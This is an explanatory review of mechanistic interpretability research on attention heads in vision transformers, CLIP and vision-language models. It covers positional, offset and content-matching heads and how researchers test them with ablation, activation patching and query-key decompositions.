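# Simple attention head operations in vision and multimodal transformers

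## What an attention head computes, and when the operation counts as simple

An attention head is a small component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models and many systems that process images. A transformer turns its input into a list of vectors, one for each token (a fragment of text or a small square of an image), and attention heads move information between these vectors. A large model has hundreds of heads or more, which develop their roles during training without anyone assigning them.

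Some heads in language models perform operations that can be described in one sentence, such as "attend to the previous token". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the computations inside trained networks, have described a fair number of them. Unlike text, images have two dimensions and no reading order, and no dictionary lists what a small square of an image can mean. Researchers therefore have to check head by head how many of the simple heads known from text have counterparts in vision. To do so, they need to know what a head computes and what would count as a simple description of it.

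### From an image to a list of vectors

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the vision transformer, or ViT, in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, changing the language architecture as little as they could. A ViT cuts an image of H by W pixels into HW/P² square patches, each P pixels wide, so a 224 by 224 image with 16 by 16 patches becomes a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each of these patches holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which one learned linear map turns into a vector of fixed length, called the patch token. Every layer updates this token, and by the last layer "the token for the top-left patch" may hold much information from elsewhere in the image.

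Attention by itself ignores order, so each patch would receive the same result if the patches were shuffled. The model therefore adds a position embedding to each patch token, a learned vector that depends only on the patch's place in the grid. At the start of training, these embeddings carry no information about the two-dimensional layout. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after training, patches close to each other have similar position embeddings, as do patches in the same row or column. Each token vector is then a sum of content and position, and a head can use either or both.

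The model adds one more token, the CLS token (short for "classification"), in front of the patches. It starts as a learned vector that stands for no part of the image, and it gathers information from the patches layer by layer. The token's final state serves as a summary of the image, from which the model predicts a label. This token brings the total for the 224-pixel picture to 197.

The tokens pass through a stack of layers, each consisting of an attention step with several heads and a feed-forward step. The feed-forward step processes every token separately, so a patch token can get information about other patches only through an attention head. ViT-Base, the smallest of the original models, has 144 heads (12 layers of 12), and ViT-Huge has 512.

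Both steps add their output to the vector already there. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream. Each component reads from it through a linear map and writes to it by addition, so what one component writes stays until another cancels it. They studied small language models, but a ViT has the same additive structure.

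### One head, step by step

At each head, three learned matrices turn every token's vector x into a query W_Q x, a key W_K x and a value W_V x. These are short vectors: ViT-Base divides its 768 dimensions among 12 heads, which leaves d = 64 for each. The head takes the dot product of one token's query with the keys of all tokens, divides each result by √d, and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to one. The weights then set the proportions in which the head mixes the values. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, the whole step is

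softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

after which an output matrix W_O maps each row back to the full width of the residual stream. To say that one token attends to another means only that the weight between them is large.

Suppose one token's scores for three tokens, after the division, are 2, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 1, which sum to 9.39, so the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The head's result for that token is 0.79 of the first value plus 0.11 of each of the other two. In a real image, the same lead of 2 gives a much smaller weight because there are more tokens. If one of 197 tokens scores 2 and the rest score 0, its weight is only 0.04. Its score would have to be about 6.6 for the weight to reach 0.79, so a head that concentrates on one patch out of 196 must score that patch far above the others.

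The four matrices are used in pairs. Before the division, the score that token i gives token j is x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j, so only the product W_Qᵀ W_K, called the query-key matrix, matters for where the head attends. If the head attends to token j, that token contributes W_O W_V x_j, so only the product W_O W_V, called the value-output matrix, matters for what the head writes. In practice, software applies W_O after mixing the values. Applying it to each value vector before the mixing gives the same result, and McCormick (2025) argues that this order is clearer to think about.

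Elhage and colleagues justify the separation with a thought experiment in which the model runs once to store every head's attention weights, then runs again with those weights fixed. In their attention-only models, the second run is linear, since it only takes weighted sums of the tokens and passes them through value-output matrices. The separation also limits what a single head can express. If a head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because what it writes depends on the word it attends to ("keep") and not on the word it attends from. Elhage and colleagues found such errors in their models.

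They also point out that a layer's output can be written as a sum over its heads. Textbooks describe the heads as producing one long concatenated vector that a large output matrix then transforms, which is mathematically equal to giving each head its own block of the matrix and adding up the results. This is useful because an experimenter can delete or swap one head's term while leaving every other head in the layer alone.

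### Three architectures, and which way attention runs

In a plain ViT, every token can attend to every other token in every layer. This bidirectional attention removes the distinction between "earlier" and "later" tokens, which most descriptions of language-model heads depend on. Joseph remarks in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* that it can be unclear which way information flows in a ViT.

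*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which pairs an image encoder, in many versions a nearly unmodified ViT, with a text encoder. OpenAI trained both on 400 million images with accompanying text. For a batch of N pairs, training raises the similarity between each image's vector and its own text's vector and lowers the N² − N similarities between mismatched pairs, so that images and texts come to share one space. To classify a picture, one encodes a sentence such as "A photo of a dog" for every candidate label and picks the label whose vector is nearest to the picture's. The encoders interact only when their output vectors are compared, so no head in CLIP attends from a word to a patch. Attention is bidirectional in the image encoder, while in the text encoder each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens.

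That restriction is called causal attention, and language models depend on it because they learn to predict each token from the tokens before it. A mask implements it by adding minus infinity to the score of every later token, which makes that token's weight zero. If the token in the worked example were second in the sequence, the third would be masked and the weights would become 0.88, 0.12 and 0.

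The third architecture is the vision-language model (VLM), which takes an image and a question and produces text. The usual example is LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). A CLIP image encoder turns the image into patch tokens. A projector, originally a single learned matrix, then maps these to vectors of the same width as the language model's word vectors. The language model, here called the language backbone, processes them together with the text. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) examined a version in which each image becomes 576 tokens, from a 24 by 24 grid.

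A VLM of this kind has attention heads in its vision encoder, which attend in both directions, and in its backbone, where attention is causal by default. The image tokens enter the backbone row by row, left to right, so, as *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026) notes, the first image token can attend to no other image token, while the last can attend to all of them. This restriction comes from how the backbone handles text, and nothing about images justifies it. A patch can attend to the patch directly above it, which lies 24 places back in the sequence, but not to the patch directly below it.

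The order of the input also limits which tokens a head can attend to. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) writes LLaVA's input as a system prompt, then the image, then the user's text. Under a causal mask, the image tokens cannot attend to the question that follows them, so any head that connects the two must attend from the text to the image. The grounding heads of VLMs fit this layout, since they attend from text to the image region it refers to.

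Some VLMs depart from the default causal mask. Google's Gemma 3 lets image tokens attend to one another in both directions but keeps everything else causal, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Google's earlier PaliGemma allows full attention across the image and the prompt, and restricts only the answer to causal attention. *PaliGemma* (2024) states that this lets the task influence how image tokens are represented. None of these masks is clearly best. When *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) compared masks on otherwise identical models, those with causal attention left an early training plateau sooner than those with bidirectional attention if the image was inside the user's message (step 647 versus 765), but later if the image came first (step 1,230 versus 895). The mask also strictly limits which tokens a head can draw on. Image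 tokens in PaliGemma can contain information about the question, while those in LLaVA cannot, so a finding about one model may not hold for the other.

An older design keeps image tokens out of the text sequence and connects image and text by cross-attention. DeepMind's Flamingo does this with extra attention blocks between the layers of the language model, which take their queries from the text and their keys and values from the image. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024) describes Flamingo and its successors. Llama 3's vision version uses the same design. *CASA* (Böhle, Royer and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the recent leading VLMs have moved to inserting image tokens into the text. It also reports that plain cross-attention comes within a few percentage points of insertion on most benchmarks when both kinds of model are trained identically.

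What a head can do depends on how the model combines text and images. With insertion, words and patches compete for weight within one softmax, and a single head can handle both. In a standard cross-attention block, the text attends only to image tokens, so the weights over the image sum to one even when the image is irrelevant to the word. Cross-attention also leaves the image vectors as the encoder produced them, whereas an insertion model updates them at each layer.

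### The heads known from language models

Three kinds of language-model head serve as the standard of comparison.

A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one, regardless of what that token is. Elhage and colleagues found a few heads in their one-layer models that respond mainly to position, including one that attends to either the current token or the previous one. They also explain how a head could attend to the previous token when each position has its own embedding. If the embeddings follow sine waves, moving one step along the sequence rotates the vector by a fixed angle, and a query-key matrix that applies that rotation will match each token with its predecessor. A previous-token head is also a component of the induction head, which finds an earlier copy of the current token and attends to the token that followed it.

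Copying heads can be identified from their value-output matrix. When a copying head attends to a token, its output raises the probability that the model will produce that same token next. Elhage and colleagues looked for this effect using the weights alone. They multiplied the value-output matrix by the model's input and output embedding matrices, which gives a table of how attending to each word affects the probability of each word, and then checked the signs of the table's eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue corresponds to a group of words that, on balance, raise their own probability when attended to. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying to a significant degree. They treat the measure as strong evidence but not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the probability of some words it ought to copy.

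*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) identifies retrieval heads in much larger models. It uses a needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a sentence at a random place in a long, unrelated text and then asks a question that only that sentence answers. As the model writes its answer, a head retrieves a token if the input token it attends to most is in the hidden sentence and is identical to the token being written. The head's retrieval score is the fraction of the hidden sentence's tokens that it retrieves, so a head that retrieves nine tokens of a ten-token sentence scores 0.9. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) uses essentially the same definition.

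Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 trials per model, in four families of language model. They report that fewer than 5% of heads are responsible for long-context retrieval. In their more detailed count, 3% to 6% of heads scored above their threshold of 0.1, and 45% to 73% scored exactly zero. When they switched off the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, accuracy on the needle test fell below 50% in every model. Switching off 50 random heads reduced accuracy much less.

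One needle said that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. With some of the retrieval heads switched off, the model mentioned the sandwich but not the park. With all of them switched off, it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge; it could still write good English but no longer used the source text. Switching off the heads cut the accuracy score by up to 23.1% on questions about recent news articles, where the model had to extract the answer from the text. It had little effect on questions that the model answered directly from what it had learned in training.

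### What it takes to call an operation simple

The three labels rest on different kinds of evidence. "Previous-token" describes where a head attends and leaves open what it writes. "Copying" describes what it writes. The retrieval score combines attention with the model's output, but never examines the value-output matrix; that the head itself carries the word across is an inference, which the switching-off experiments support. A head deserves to have its operation called simple if it passes three tests:

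1. The attention test: a short rule predicts where the head attends, on inputs that played no part in finding the rule.
2. The output test: what the head writes into the residual stream fits the rule.
3. The intervention test: changing or removing the head's contribution alters the model's behaviour in the way the rule predicts.

Requiring a short description excludes some heads whose behaviour is fully known. Elhage and colleagues could write out the complete behaviour of a one-layer model as tables of word combinations, but a single table has around 2.5 billion entries. Requiring the description to hold on new inputs guards against a more common mistake, labelling a head from too few examples. ViT-Base has 144 heads, and anyone who browses their attention on a handful of photographs will find one that seems to pick out dogs' ears. The online note *Attention Head Labels* treats every head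 label as a hypothesis and recommends checking it against baselines: shuffled labels, a rule based on position alone, or the typical behaviour of heads in the same layer.

An attention map, the picture of a head's weights laid over a sentence or an image, can satisfy only the attention test, because it reflects the query-key matrix and not the value-output matrix. A token may receive a weight of 0.9 but have such a small value vector that the head writes almost nothing from it. Two heads with the same map can also have opposite effects. *Attention Head Labels* gives the example "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Several heads attend to "Mary" from the end of this sentence. Some raise the probability of "Mary" as the next word and others lower it, but their maps don't show which heads do which. In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) likewise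 caution that when a head in a VLM attends to the correct object, this does not establish that the model needs the head to find it.

Masking, also called ablation, is the simplest intervention. The experimenter removes a head's term from the sum, by setting it to zero or replacing it with its average over many inputs, and measures what the model can no longer do. The average is less disruptive, because later layers have adapted to a typical contribution from the head, and a zero may disturb them for reasons unrelated to the information the head carries. A fall in accuracy means little unless it is compared with the fall caused by removing the same number of random heads. The kind of error also shows whether the damage is specific. In the work of Wu and colleagues, the wrong answers were fluent, whereas a model that had simply broken would have produced gibberish.

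Masking can also understate a head's contribution, so a small drop in performance is weak evidence that the head did nothing. In the John and Mary example, removing the heads that promote "Mary" lowers performance less than expected because other heads that had contributed little take over.

Activation patching can show which piece of information a head supplies, whereas masking shows that the model depends on the head. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, describe patching as modifying activations in pairs of contrasting inputs to isolate the components that matter. Usually, one runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, inserts an internal vector from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes accordingly. Joseph gives an example from a plain ViT in which changing what one head in layer 11 passed to the CLS token was enough to turn the prediction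 from tabby cat to Border collie. That head's attention had been gathering information from the cat's ears and face. This is a single demonstration, made before anyone had a rule to test for what the head does, and Joseph lists as an open problem whether the head does the same for other images that contain both cats and dogs.

In vision, the output test is usually the hardest of the three. A language model has a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens, so we can check which ones a head's output makes more likely. A ViT has no equivalent vocabulary. Joseph points out that a yellow patch on a goldfinch might stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". The 1,000 labels of ImageNet, the dataset on which many ViTs learn to classify, can serve as a makeshift vocabulary, but a poor one, because they don't include colours or positions in the frame. The test is easier with CLIP, which maps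 images and texts into a shared space, so any phrase can be a candidate description of what a head contributes to the final image vector.

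## Heads that attend to a fixed place or a fixed distance

The closest visual counterpart of a previous-token head would attend from each patch to one in a fixed direction, such as the patch on its left, whatever the two patches show. Before transformers, most image models were convolutional networks, in which every layer combines each pixel with its near neighbours. Attention does not require this, so when researchers began to build image models from it, it was unclear whether trained heads would learn to attend to neighbours anyway.

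### Building a convolution out of heads

A convolution with a K × K kernel slides a small window over the image. At every pixel, it multiplies each of the K² pixel vectors in the window by a matrix that depends only on the vector's position in the window, then adds up the results. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019) proved in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers* that attention heads can do the same. Each head attends from every pixel to the pixel at one fixed shift, such as one row up, and its value-output matrix serves as the kernel's matrix for that shift. With K² heads, one for every shift in the window, the layer's output is the convolution.

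To make a head attend this way, let δ be the shift from the attending pixel to some other pixel, and let that pixel's score be

−α‖δ − Δ‖²

The score peaks where δ equals Δ and falls with the squared distance between them, faster for larger α. A head can only compute scores as dot products, so the score must take that form. Multiplied out, it is −α‖δ‖² + 2α(Δ₁δ₁ + Δ₂δ₂) − α‖Δ‖². The last term is the same for every pixel, so it doesn't change the softmax. The rest is the dot product of (‖δ‖², δ₁, δ₂), which describes the shift, and −α(1, −2Δ₁, −2Δ₂), which is fixed for each head, so three numbers are enough to encode each shift. The proof sets the ordinary query and key weights to zero, so image content doesn't affect where the head attends. It does need a relative position encoding, which gives the head the shift between two pixels instead of the position of each.

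Such a head attends more sharply as α grows. On a large grid, far from the edges, the weight on the target pixel is 1/S², where S = 1 + 2e^(−α) + 2e^(−4α) + … sums over the steps along one axis. For α = 2, S is about 1.27 and the target gets 62% of the attention, while each of its four direct neighbours gets 8.4% and each diagonal neighbour 1.1%. For α = 5, the target gets 97%. Some attention always goes to other pixels, but Cordonnier and colleagues show that this share shrinks exponentially as α grows.

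A proof that heads can do this doesn't show that they learn to, so Cordonnier and colleagues also trained a six-layer attention model with nine heads per layer on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. In one version, the heads used only the score above and learned their own Δ and α, starting from random shifts. The heads spread out into a grid around the attending pixel, close to it in the first two layers and farther away in later ones. This model matched a small convolutional network at 93.8% accuracy, but its heads could not use content, so the result shows only which positions are useful. A better test is the version with learned position encodings and ordinary content matching. Averaged over 100 test images, the attention of some heads in layers 2 and 3 still fell on a pixel at a constant shift, while other heads followed the content. This version was less accurate,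 at 87.1%, probably because it was harder to train.

The tokens of a ViT are patches rather than pixels, which changes the number of heads needed to express a convolution. A window centred on a pixel at the edge of a patch reaches into the next patch, so a head has to fetch whole neighbouring patches. *Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves that (2⌈(K − 1)/2P⌉ + 1)² heads are enough for a K × K kernel on patches P pixels wide, where the brackets mean rounding up. If K is smaller than 2P, this is at most nine, because the window touches only the patch itself and its eight neighbours. Nine heads on 16-pixel patches can therefore express any kernel up to 31 pixels across, whereas heads that work on single pixels need 25 for a 5 × 5 kernel. The paper also proves that eight heads are too few for kernels of 3 × 3 and larger.

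They consider this realistic because ViT-Base has 12 heads per layer. However, ViT-Base doesn't meet their theorem's two other conditions. Each head must be at least as wide as the full token vector, but a head in ViT-Base has only a twelfth of that width. The construction also needs relative position encodings, and the original ViT uses only absolute embeddings. A head in ViT-Base may still attend to the patch on the left, but it can pass on only a 64-dimensional projection of that patch's token vector.

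### How far trained heads reach

The usual measure of locality is the mean attention distance. This is the average distance from a patch to the patches it attends to, weighted by attention and averaged over all attending patches and many images. For a head that always attends to the patch on the left, it is one patch width. For a head that spreads its attention evenly over a 14 by 14 grid, it is about 7.3 patch widths.

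Dosovitskiy and colleagues reported this measure for the first ViTs. In the lowest layers, some heads already attended to most of the image while others attended to nearby patches, and attention distances grew with depth. When they put a convolutional network in front of the transformer, the short-range heads became less pronounced. They took this as a sign that those heads serve the same function as early convolutional layers, which seems right because fewer heads learned that function when the convolutional network already performed it.

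Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, averaged attention distance over 5,000 images and found the same mixture of local and global heads in the lowest layers, with only global heads in the highest. These models were trained on JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of some 300 million images. When Raghu and colleagues trained the two larger architectures on ImageNet alone, the lower layers did not learn to attend locally, and the models were much less accurate. They concluded that local information matters in the early layers and that a ViT needs a lot of data to learn to use it. They also compared the output of first-layer heads with the early layers of a convolutional network. The most local heads were the most similar to those layers, and the similarity fell steadily as more global heads were included. This is evidence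 about what local heads output, but a general similarity does not identify any particular operation.

The apparent effect of data was partly an effect of the training method. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) compared ViTs trained in six ways: with labels, with captions (CLIP), by matching altered views of the same unlabelled picture (DINO and MoCo), and by filling in hidden patches (MAE and BEiT). MAE learned from ImageNet alone, without labels, and has local heads even in its deeper layers. Filling in a missing patch requires information from its neighbours, so the task itself may teach locality with fewer images. In all six models, the average attention distance started high and fell around layers 3 to 6. It then rose again in all but MAE and BEiT. Unlike convolutional networks, most ViTs therefore don't move steadily from local to global processing.

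The depth at which heads attend locally also varies in newer encoders, even with the same architecture and training objective. *Growing to See* (2026) measures attention in DINOv3, Meta's successor to DINO, under several pretraining schedules. With ordinary training, attention distances are shortest around layer 11. Two methods that start with a shallow network and add layers during pretraining shift this local phase earlier, to layers 3 to 6.

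All of these results share a weakness, which is that a short mean distance does not show that a head follows a positional rule. Neighbouring patches tend to show the same object, so a head that matches patches by content will also attend to nearby patches. To separate the two, *Objects as Addresses* (2026) takes one selected head in each of eight encoders, including DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP (a later relative of CLIP), and replaces its attention with a map that depends only on distance and has the same mean distance. It then tests whether two patches of the same object attend to more similar places than two patches of different objects. In DINOv2, the real attention scores 0.870, where 0.5 is chance, while the distance-only map scores 0.518 and attention taken from a different image scores 0.523. The real attention beats both controls in all eight encoders. The selection favoured heads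 that respond to objects, so this is not evidence against positional heads, but it does show that two heads in current encoders can have the same mean distance and follow different rules.

### Offsets, corners and edges

Averaging attention maps over many images removes the effect of content and reveals heads that follow a positional rule. Walmer and colleagues took the attention maps of all patches in 5,000 images, shifted each map to centre the attending patch, and averaged them. The result shows attention that stays in the same place relative to the attending patch. Some heads attended almost entirely to the attending patch itself, some to a round neighbourhood, and some to a stretch of the same row or column. Others attended to a spot directly beside, above or below the attending patch, and the researchers named these Offset Local Attention Heads. They found them in all 20 ViTs they examined,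 including CLIP's image encoders, and a few of the larger models also had heads with diagonal offsets. In models trained with labels, captions or matched views, offset heads typically occur only in the first three to six layers.

*AttentionViz* (2023) is an interactive tool for browsing the attention of whole models at once. Its users also saw row-shaped attention: a ViT often processes an image row by row, whereas a convolution uses a square window.

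Walmer and colleagues argue that ViTs need offset heads. Attending to a round neighbourhood can reveal that an eye is near a beak but not which is on the left, and a ViT has no other built-in way to check. The argument is plausible, and finding such heads under six kinds of training supports it. But the evidence is averaged attention maps, and the study didn't remove any heads to test whether the models need them. Even if every model learns offset heads, they may be dispensable, or several may do the same job. Averaging over thousands of images can also hide how often an individual image shifts a head's attention away from its usual place.

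Other heads seem to select patches by their position in the image rather than by their offset from the attending patch. Joseph, working with Neel Nanda, looked through the heads of a ViT that represents each image as 50 tokens, a 7 by 7 grid of patches plus the CLS token. The first layer looked "extremely geometric", and three heads received informal names without exact definitions: a corner head, an edges head and a modulus head. "Modulus" presumably refers to a pattern that repeats every seven tokens, which would pick out a column on this grid. Mean distance would miss these patterns. A head that attends to the corners from every position has a large mean distance, so it would count as global even though its rule is as rigid as that of an offset head.

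This was a visual inspection, and nobody removed or altered the heads to test the effect on the model. The findings also call for caution because Joseph describes patterns in the attention scores before the softmax, and remarks that these sometimes look more interpretable than the weights after it. The scores affect a head's output only through the weights, and a neat pattern of scores that differ by a few tenths would barely change those weights.

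Vision needs a whole family of such heads because a patch has neighbours in several directions. A previous-token head in text attends one step back, but covering a patch's immediate neighbourhood takes eight offsets, out of 27 × 27 − 1 = 728 possible shifts on a 14 by 14 grid. In text only the first token lacks a predecessor, whereas 14 of the 196 patches have no left neighbour. At those patches, a head that attends to the left neighbour has to attend elsewhere, because its weights must add up to one.

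A language model head can also attend to the previous token without using exact positions. The causal mask removes every token after the current one, so a head that scores later tokens higher than earlier ones, but gives its own token a low score, attends most to the previous token. A ViT has no causal mask, so its heads need information about where patches are. The backbone of a VLM does have one, and it receives the image tokens as a sequence, row by row. A previous-token head there should therefore attend to the patch on the left, except at the start of each row, where it would attend to the last patch of the row above.

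### Where the position information comes from

Part of the query-key score in the original ViT depends only on the position embeddings of the two patches. If the query-key matrix maps each position's embedding to a vector that matches the embedding of the position above it, the head attends upward. If the matrix instead matches a component shared by all queries with the embeddings of the four corners, the head attends to the corners from every position. Both kinds of head need position embeddings with an orderly layout.

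In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) examined that layout in four ViTs with learned absolute embeddings. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal vectors as sums of a few reusable features. In a ViT-Base trained with labels, 20 of the autoencoder's 3,840 features responded to position. Most of these covered a band of one or two rows or columns, and together the bands tiled the grid. When they deleted the row features, a patch's row became much harder to read from its vector, while its column stayed readable. They also showed that the model depends on these coordinates by exchanging the features between patches. Exchanges between patches at the same place in different images lowered ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.7 points, and exchanges between different places in one image lowered it by 24 to 31 points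 more.

A head that looks one row up thus has a row coordinate to work with. The experiments don't show which heads use it.

Many recent encoders, DINOv3 among them, have replaced these embeddings with two-dimensional rotary encodings, known as RoPE, which leave the patch tokens alone and act inside each head. The 64 dimensions of a query or key form 32 pairs, and each pair is a point in a plane. The model rotates 16 of the points by an angle proportional to the patch's row and the other 16 by an angle proportional to its column. Take one of the row planes, with an angle of θ per row. For an attending patch in row r and another patch in row s, this plane contributes

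|q||k| cos(θ(s − r) + φ)

to the score, where q and k are the unrotated points and φ is the angle between them. The rows enter only through their difference. If q and k hardly vary from patch to patch, the head can learn φ = −θΔ, and the contribution then peaks at a shift of Δ rows. A single cosine repeats, so it has other peaks, but several planes with different values of θ agree only at Δ. The column planes do the same for columns. Rotary encodings therefore supply ready-made what absolute embeddings leave to training.

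Rotary position embeddings (RoPE) do not supply absolute position, which a head that attends to a corner needs. In four RoPE models, Mannes and colleagues could read a patch's row and column from the vector entering the fifth layer with 95% to 100% accuracy at the border of the image, but only 14% to 56% in the interior. The edge evidently serves as a reference point. This is likely because a head that attends to patches on the left has none to attend to in the first column, so its output there differs from its output elsewhere.

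Mannes and colleagues then looked for heads that carry position by switching off the rotations, which leaves the rest of a head intact. They measured spatial structure, the tendency of nearby patches to have similar vectors because of position alone. When all rotations were off in the first six of 12 layers, the later layers, with rotations on, rebuilt 50% to 71% of the lost structure. Next they kept one head's rotations off in those later layers as well. Most of the heads that mattered restored position along a single axis. In one ViT-Base, keeping head 6's rotations off lowered accuracy by 5.2 percentage points in reading rows and 0.1 in reading columns. In DINOv3, keeping head 2's rotations off lowered it by 9.3 points for columns and 0.9 for rows.

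These heads also matter for classification, but mainly when the early rotations are disrupted. In each of three classifiers, the head that contributed most to the recovery was also the one whose removal reduced accuracy most, by 4.3 to 7.6 points. The probability of that match by chance is 1 in 864. With the early rotations intact, removing the same head reduced accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.2 points.

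The evidence doesn't show that these heads are the row and column heads in Walmer's averaged maps. "Head 6" here means the sixth-numbered head in each of six layers, so it refers to six separate heads that share only a number. The attention statistics that Mannes and colleagues examined also don't explain what the heads compute. Mannes and colleagues intervened on heads without identifying a rule that the heads follow, and Walmer and colleagues did not test their positional rule with an intervention.

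The same study also shows that a head's behaviour can't be safely inferred from the information available to it. A model trained with both kinds of encoding fell from 80.5% to 37.4% accuracy without its rotations, even though each patch's exact position became slightly easier to read from its vector (88.6%, up from 85.1%). The heads had not learned to rely on the position information in the vectors.

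### Heads with the position built in

If positional heads are useful, a designer can provide them from the start. d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *ConViT*, took a ViT of 12 layers and gave the heads in the first ten the attention pattern of Cordonnier's construction as a starting point, with 4, 9 or 16 heads to imitate kernels of 2 × 2, 3 × 3 or 4 × 4. Each head computes one set of weights from content and another from position, and mixes them:

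(1 − g) · softmax(content scores) + g · softmax(position scores)

The gate g is a learned number between 0 and 1 that starts at about 0.73, so every head begins mostly positional but can become less so during training. D'Ascoli and colleagues first tried adding the two kinds of score before a single softmax, but the position scores were so much larger that the heads ignored content, which helped early in training and hurt later. With the gate, ConViT was more accurate on ImageNet than DeiT, the comparable ordinary ViT, and its advantage was greatest when training images were scarce. That fits the finding of Raghu and colleagues that large ViTs trained with labels on too little data do not learn to attend locally.

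*LookHere* (2024), by Fuller, Kyrollos and colleagues, fixes the direction in which a head attends instead of an exact shift. It removes the position embeddings and gives eight of the 12 heads in every layer a compass direction each. A right-facing head can attend only to patches within a field of view of, for example, 90 degrees to the right, and its scores fall in proportion to distance. The other four heads can attend to the whole image. Ordinary ViTs do poorly on images larger than those in training, and the researchers suspected that this happens because heads learn rules such as "attend to the area above", which fail when the model has to stretch its position embeddings or create new ones for the extra patches. A direction built into the mask stays correct at any size. LookHere models trained on images 224 pixels wide and tested at 1,024 pixels beat two-dimensional RoPE by 21.7% on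 ImageNet. At the training size, the gain in classification averaged 1.6%.

In the ablations, performance depended on having directional masks, but many sets of directions worked about equally well, as did different rates at which attention declined with distance. Removing the distance penalty harmed performance on larger images. These models seem to need heads that distinguish left from right and near from far, but not the precise grid of shifts that a convolution uses. The result shows that a network can benefit from such heads when they are built in. Because the designers imposed the directions, it doesn't show that an ordinary ViT works this way.

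Designers can also encourage heads to attend to separate regions by changing the training loss instead of the architecture. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) adds such loss terms to DINOv2. In its example, a photograph of doughnuts in front of a box, every head of the original model attends at least partly to the box. With the first added term, four of the heads each concentrate on a doughnut in the part of the frame that the head favours on average. A second term produces heads that attend to the box and avoid the doughnuts. These heads respond to both position and content, so averaging their attention maps over many images would make them look more purely positional than they are.

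## Heads that match patches by content and separate objects from background

A positional head follows the same rule whatever the patches show. A purely content-based head would score pairs of patches only by what they show, for example by attending from any ear patch to any snout patch. Many heads could use both content and position, and researchers can't tell from an attention map alone which of the two produced a large weight. To find out, they can decompose the query-key matrix or compare attention maps with outlines of the objects in the image.

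### Taking the attention score apart

Before the softmax, and leaving aside the division by √d, the score from patch i to patch j is x_iᵀ W x_j, where W is the head's query-key matrix. Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, rewrote this matrix with the singular value decomposition, a standard method that turns any matrix into a sum of simpler ones:

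W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term is a singular mode. The direction u represents a feature of the attending token, v represents a feature of the token it attends to, and σ is the strength of the link between them. The mode adds σ(u · x_i)(v · x_j) to the score. For example, if σ = 4, u · x_i = 3 and v · x_j = 2, the mode adds 24, or 3 after the division by √64 = 8. A head in ViT-Base has at most 64 modes, because its queries and keys have 64 dimensions.

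The u directions are orthogonal to one another, and so are the v directions. A token that lies exactly along one u therefore attends only according to the matching v, so each mode may correspond to a short rule such as "ears attend to snouts". Because two negative components also multiply to a positive number, the same mode also links whatever lies opposite to "ear" with whatever lies opposite to "snout".

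Pan and colleagues report that many modes link recognisable things, such as two parts of an object, two related objects, or an object and its background. But even a clear example can be ambiguous. A mode that seems to link ears with snouts might instead respond to height in the frame, since ears usually appear above snouts.

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) addresses this by splitting the tokens as well as the matrix. Its method, BFD, starts by averaging a layer's token vectors over all images and all positions, which gives the layer mean m. It then averages the tokens at each grid position over all images and subtracts m, which gives the position mean p. What remains of an individual token is its content residual c, so

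x = m + p + c

A patch in the top left corner of a beach photograph has the same m as every other patch and the same p as every other top-left patch, so only its c depends on the photograph.

Splitting both tokens into three parts makes the score a sum of nine products. The product of two content residuals, c_iᵀ W c_j, is content matching in the strict sense, while p_iᵀ W p_j can make a head attend at a fixed offset. Products of content with position correspond to rules like "patches in the upper half attend to eyes" or "patches that show fur attend to the centre". BFD computes each mode's contribution to each product and squares it to get an energy. It then averages the two directions of every mixed product, which leaves six types of interaction.

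BFD's position and content labels don't fully separate the two. Photographers tend to put sky at the top and objects in the middle, so the average top-row patch looks a little like sky, and BFD counts that resemblance as position. The paper checks the split by training a linear classifier to predict where a patch came from. The classifier succeeds on whole tokens in early layers and does no better than chance on content residuals. But subtracting each position's mean guarantees chance performance if the same images are used to compute the means and train the classifier. The residuals could still contain position information in another form, for example if central patches vary more than those at the edge.

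### How much of the score is content

The BFD study analyzed a ViT-B/16 trained with labels and a DINOv2-B/14 trained without them, using 5,000 images from ImageNet's validation set. Each model has 12 layers of 12 heads. In both, the content-content and content-position products hold most of the energy, especially in the deeper layers. Some modes are purely positional and look like left-to-right sweeps or waves across the grid.

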